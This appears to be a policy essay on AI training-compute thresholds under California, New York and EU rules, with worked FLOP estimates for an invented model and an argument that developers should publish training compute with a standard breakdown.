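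Under California's law, and New York's from 2027, the most natural count is 9.4 × 10^25, so the model would not be covered. But a regulator could argue that generating the synthetic data was part of the original training run, which would bring the model above the threshold.

The model would have met New York's earlier dollar test but still fallen below the FLOP threshold, so it would not have been covered on that basis. Pretraining and RL updates alone would cost about $240 million at 35% utilisation and October's median advertised price of $3.53 per H100-hour. However, the 2025 draft's rule on distillation could have covered the model if the larger model was itself a frontier model and the two had similar capabilities.

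The EU's definition matters more for smaller models. If every amount in the example were a tenth as large, pretraining and RL updates would total 8.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, but the total under the EU's rules would be 1.06 × 10^25. The developer would have to notify the Commission only because the EU also counts rollouts and synthetic data. If it published all the synthetic data, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the EU total would fall to 9.4 × 10^24.

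The margin of error could have the same effect. An honest estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOPs for the smaller model would be within the permitted 30% of the true figure, but below the threshold.

### If capable models need fewer FLOPs

The main objection to compute thresholds is that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer FLOPs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts FLOPs as California does, SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports for these models.

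The problem is more serious for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish advances in training methods. This is meant to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If the necessary clusters become small enough to hide, publishing the methods would help covert projects. In the same LessWrong thread, 2001zhaozhao concluded that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long as expected under Plan A.

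At 35% utilisation, completing 10^26 FLOPs in six months takes about 19,000 H100s. If better methods reduced the requirement tenfold, about 1,900 would be enough, and inspectors could miss a cluster that small much more easily.

Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs, which would need roughly 280,000 H100s for six months. Monitoring could still detect frontier training runs, even if older capabilities come to require little compute.

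This reply works if the main danger comes from the newest models. If a particular capability is dangerous in itself, such as helping to make a biological weapon, monitoring only delays its spread. At the fourfold yearly improvement that SemiAnalysis cited, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOPs today would take less than 10^26 in about 20 months.

Supporters of thresholds also don't expect FLOPs to measure danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, but argues against using it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs. Compute is useful as a filter because regulators can know it before anyone can test the model's abilities, and because outsiders can verify it.

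A filter used this way will still miss some capable models, so the law needs another way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOPs and can change the threshold as methods improve. California has no equivalent power to designate a model. From January 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make the change. The EU's approach is better suited to rapid gains in efficiency, though it gives developers less certainty about which models the law covers.

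### The case for publishing training compute

On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems, called on AI companies to publish the training compute of each model. Ritchie (2026) summarises the argument, which she developed with colleagues, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

AI improves because developers use more compute and because they learn to use it better. If most progress comes from more compute, the time needed to build chip factories, data centres and power supplies limits how fast AI can improve. If it comes mainly from using compute better, AI could improve much faster. Outsiders can't tell which matters more, because they don't know how much compute the leading models used.

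Epoch AI's estimates are very uncertain, and half the models in Our World in Data's chart have no estimate. Almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough figure. Ritchie points out that companies already know these numbers and could publish them immediately, while other kinds of transparency, such as a system for reporting security incidents, take time to set up.

According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It would be circular for researchers to use such an estimate to find out how much compute contributed to those scores.

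A published compute figure would help most alongside a measure of capability, because readers could then separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOPs to train, three times as many as its predecessor, but matching it with the old methods would have taken 9 × 10^26. More compute then accounts for a factor of three and better methods for another factor of three. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, an earlier appeal to machine-learning researchers, gave the same reason for reporting compute and added that it would help with forecasting and regulation.

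But knowing the compute used for one model isn't enough to fully separate the two causes, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. If a shortage of chips limits experiments, it also limits know-how. To judge how fast AI could advance, outsiders would also need to know a company's total R&D compute.

### Why developers keep the figure secret

Competitors can use a FLOP count to judge how efficient a developer's methods are. If a rival's model is as good as a company's own but took a third of the compute, the company learns that a large improvement is possible and may look for it. Outsiders can also use the figure to help estimate a model's size, as Nesov did for the Opus 4 models, and from that the cost of running it and the profit on each sale.

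Investors might react too, as they did to DeepSeek's low training cost. A leading developer also might not want to show how little a competitor would need to spend.

These concerns are reasonable, but a single total reveals less than a full description of the training run. For example, 9.4 × 10^25 FLOPs could come from training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 78 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion on 39 trillion. Publishing the figure a few months after the model's release would further reduce its value to competitors. The delayed figure would still be useful for studying long-term progress, though less so for judging a new model.

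### What a published figure would have to specify

In a comment on Ritchie's article, Kevin Lacker predicted that companies would count FLOPs differently, making their figures inconsistent. He added that FLOPs on older A100 chips are worth less than those on newer systems. A common definition would solve the first problem. The second matters less, because a FLOP count measures operations, whichever chip performs them. Developers should still state the number format, since operations on 4-bit and 16-bit numbers aren't equivalent.

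A comparable figure would also need to specify:

- which version of the model it covers, and whether it includes the base model and earlier updates
- the FLOPs for pretraining, fine-tuning and RL separately
- whether it includes discarded rollouts, synthetic data and abandoned runs
- whether the model learned from a larger one, and how much compute that model took
- how the developer estimated the figure, and the margin of error

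The easiest first step would be to publish the figure that developers already have to give the European Commission. Any company with a model on the EU market that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs should have this figure and an explanation of how it was calculated. A breakdown by stage would make the figure much more useful, because the EU's total combines activities that use chips very differently.

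For the invented model, the developer could publish a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOPs, accurate to within 30%, with 68% for pretraining, 21% for RL and 11% for synthetic data. It would also state that the total excludes failed experiments and the training of the larger model. Readers could then subtract the synthetic data to get the narrower count of 9.4 × 10^25, or add the larger model's training to see how much compute the new model depended on.
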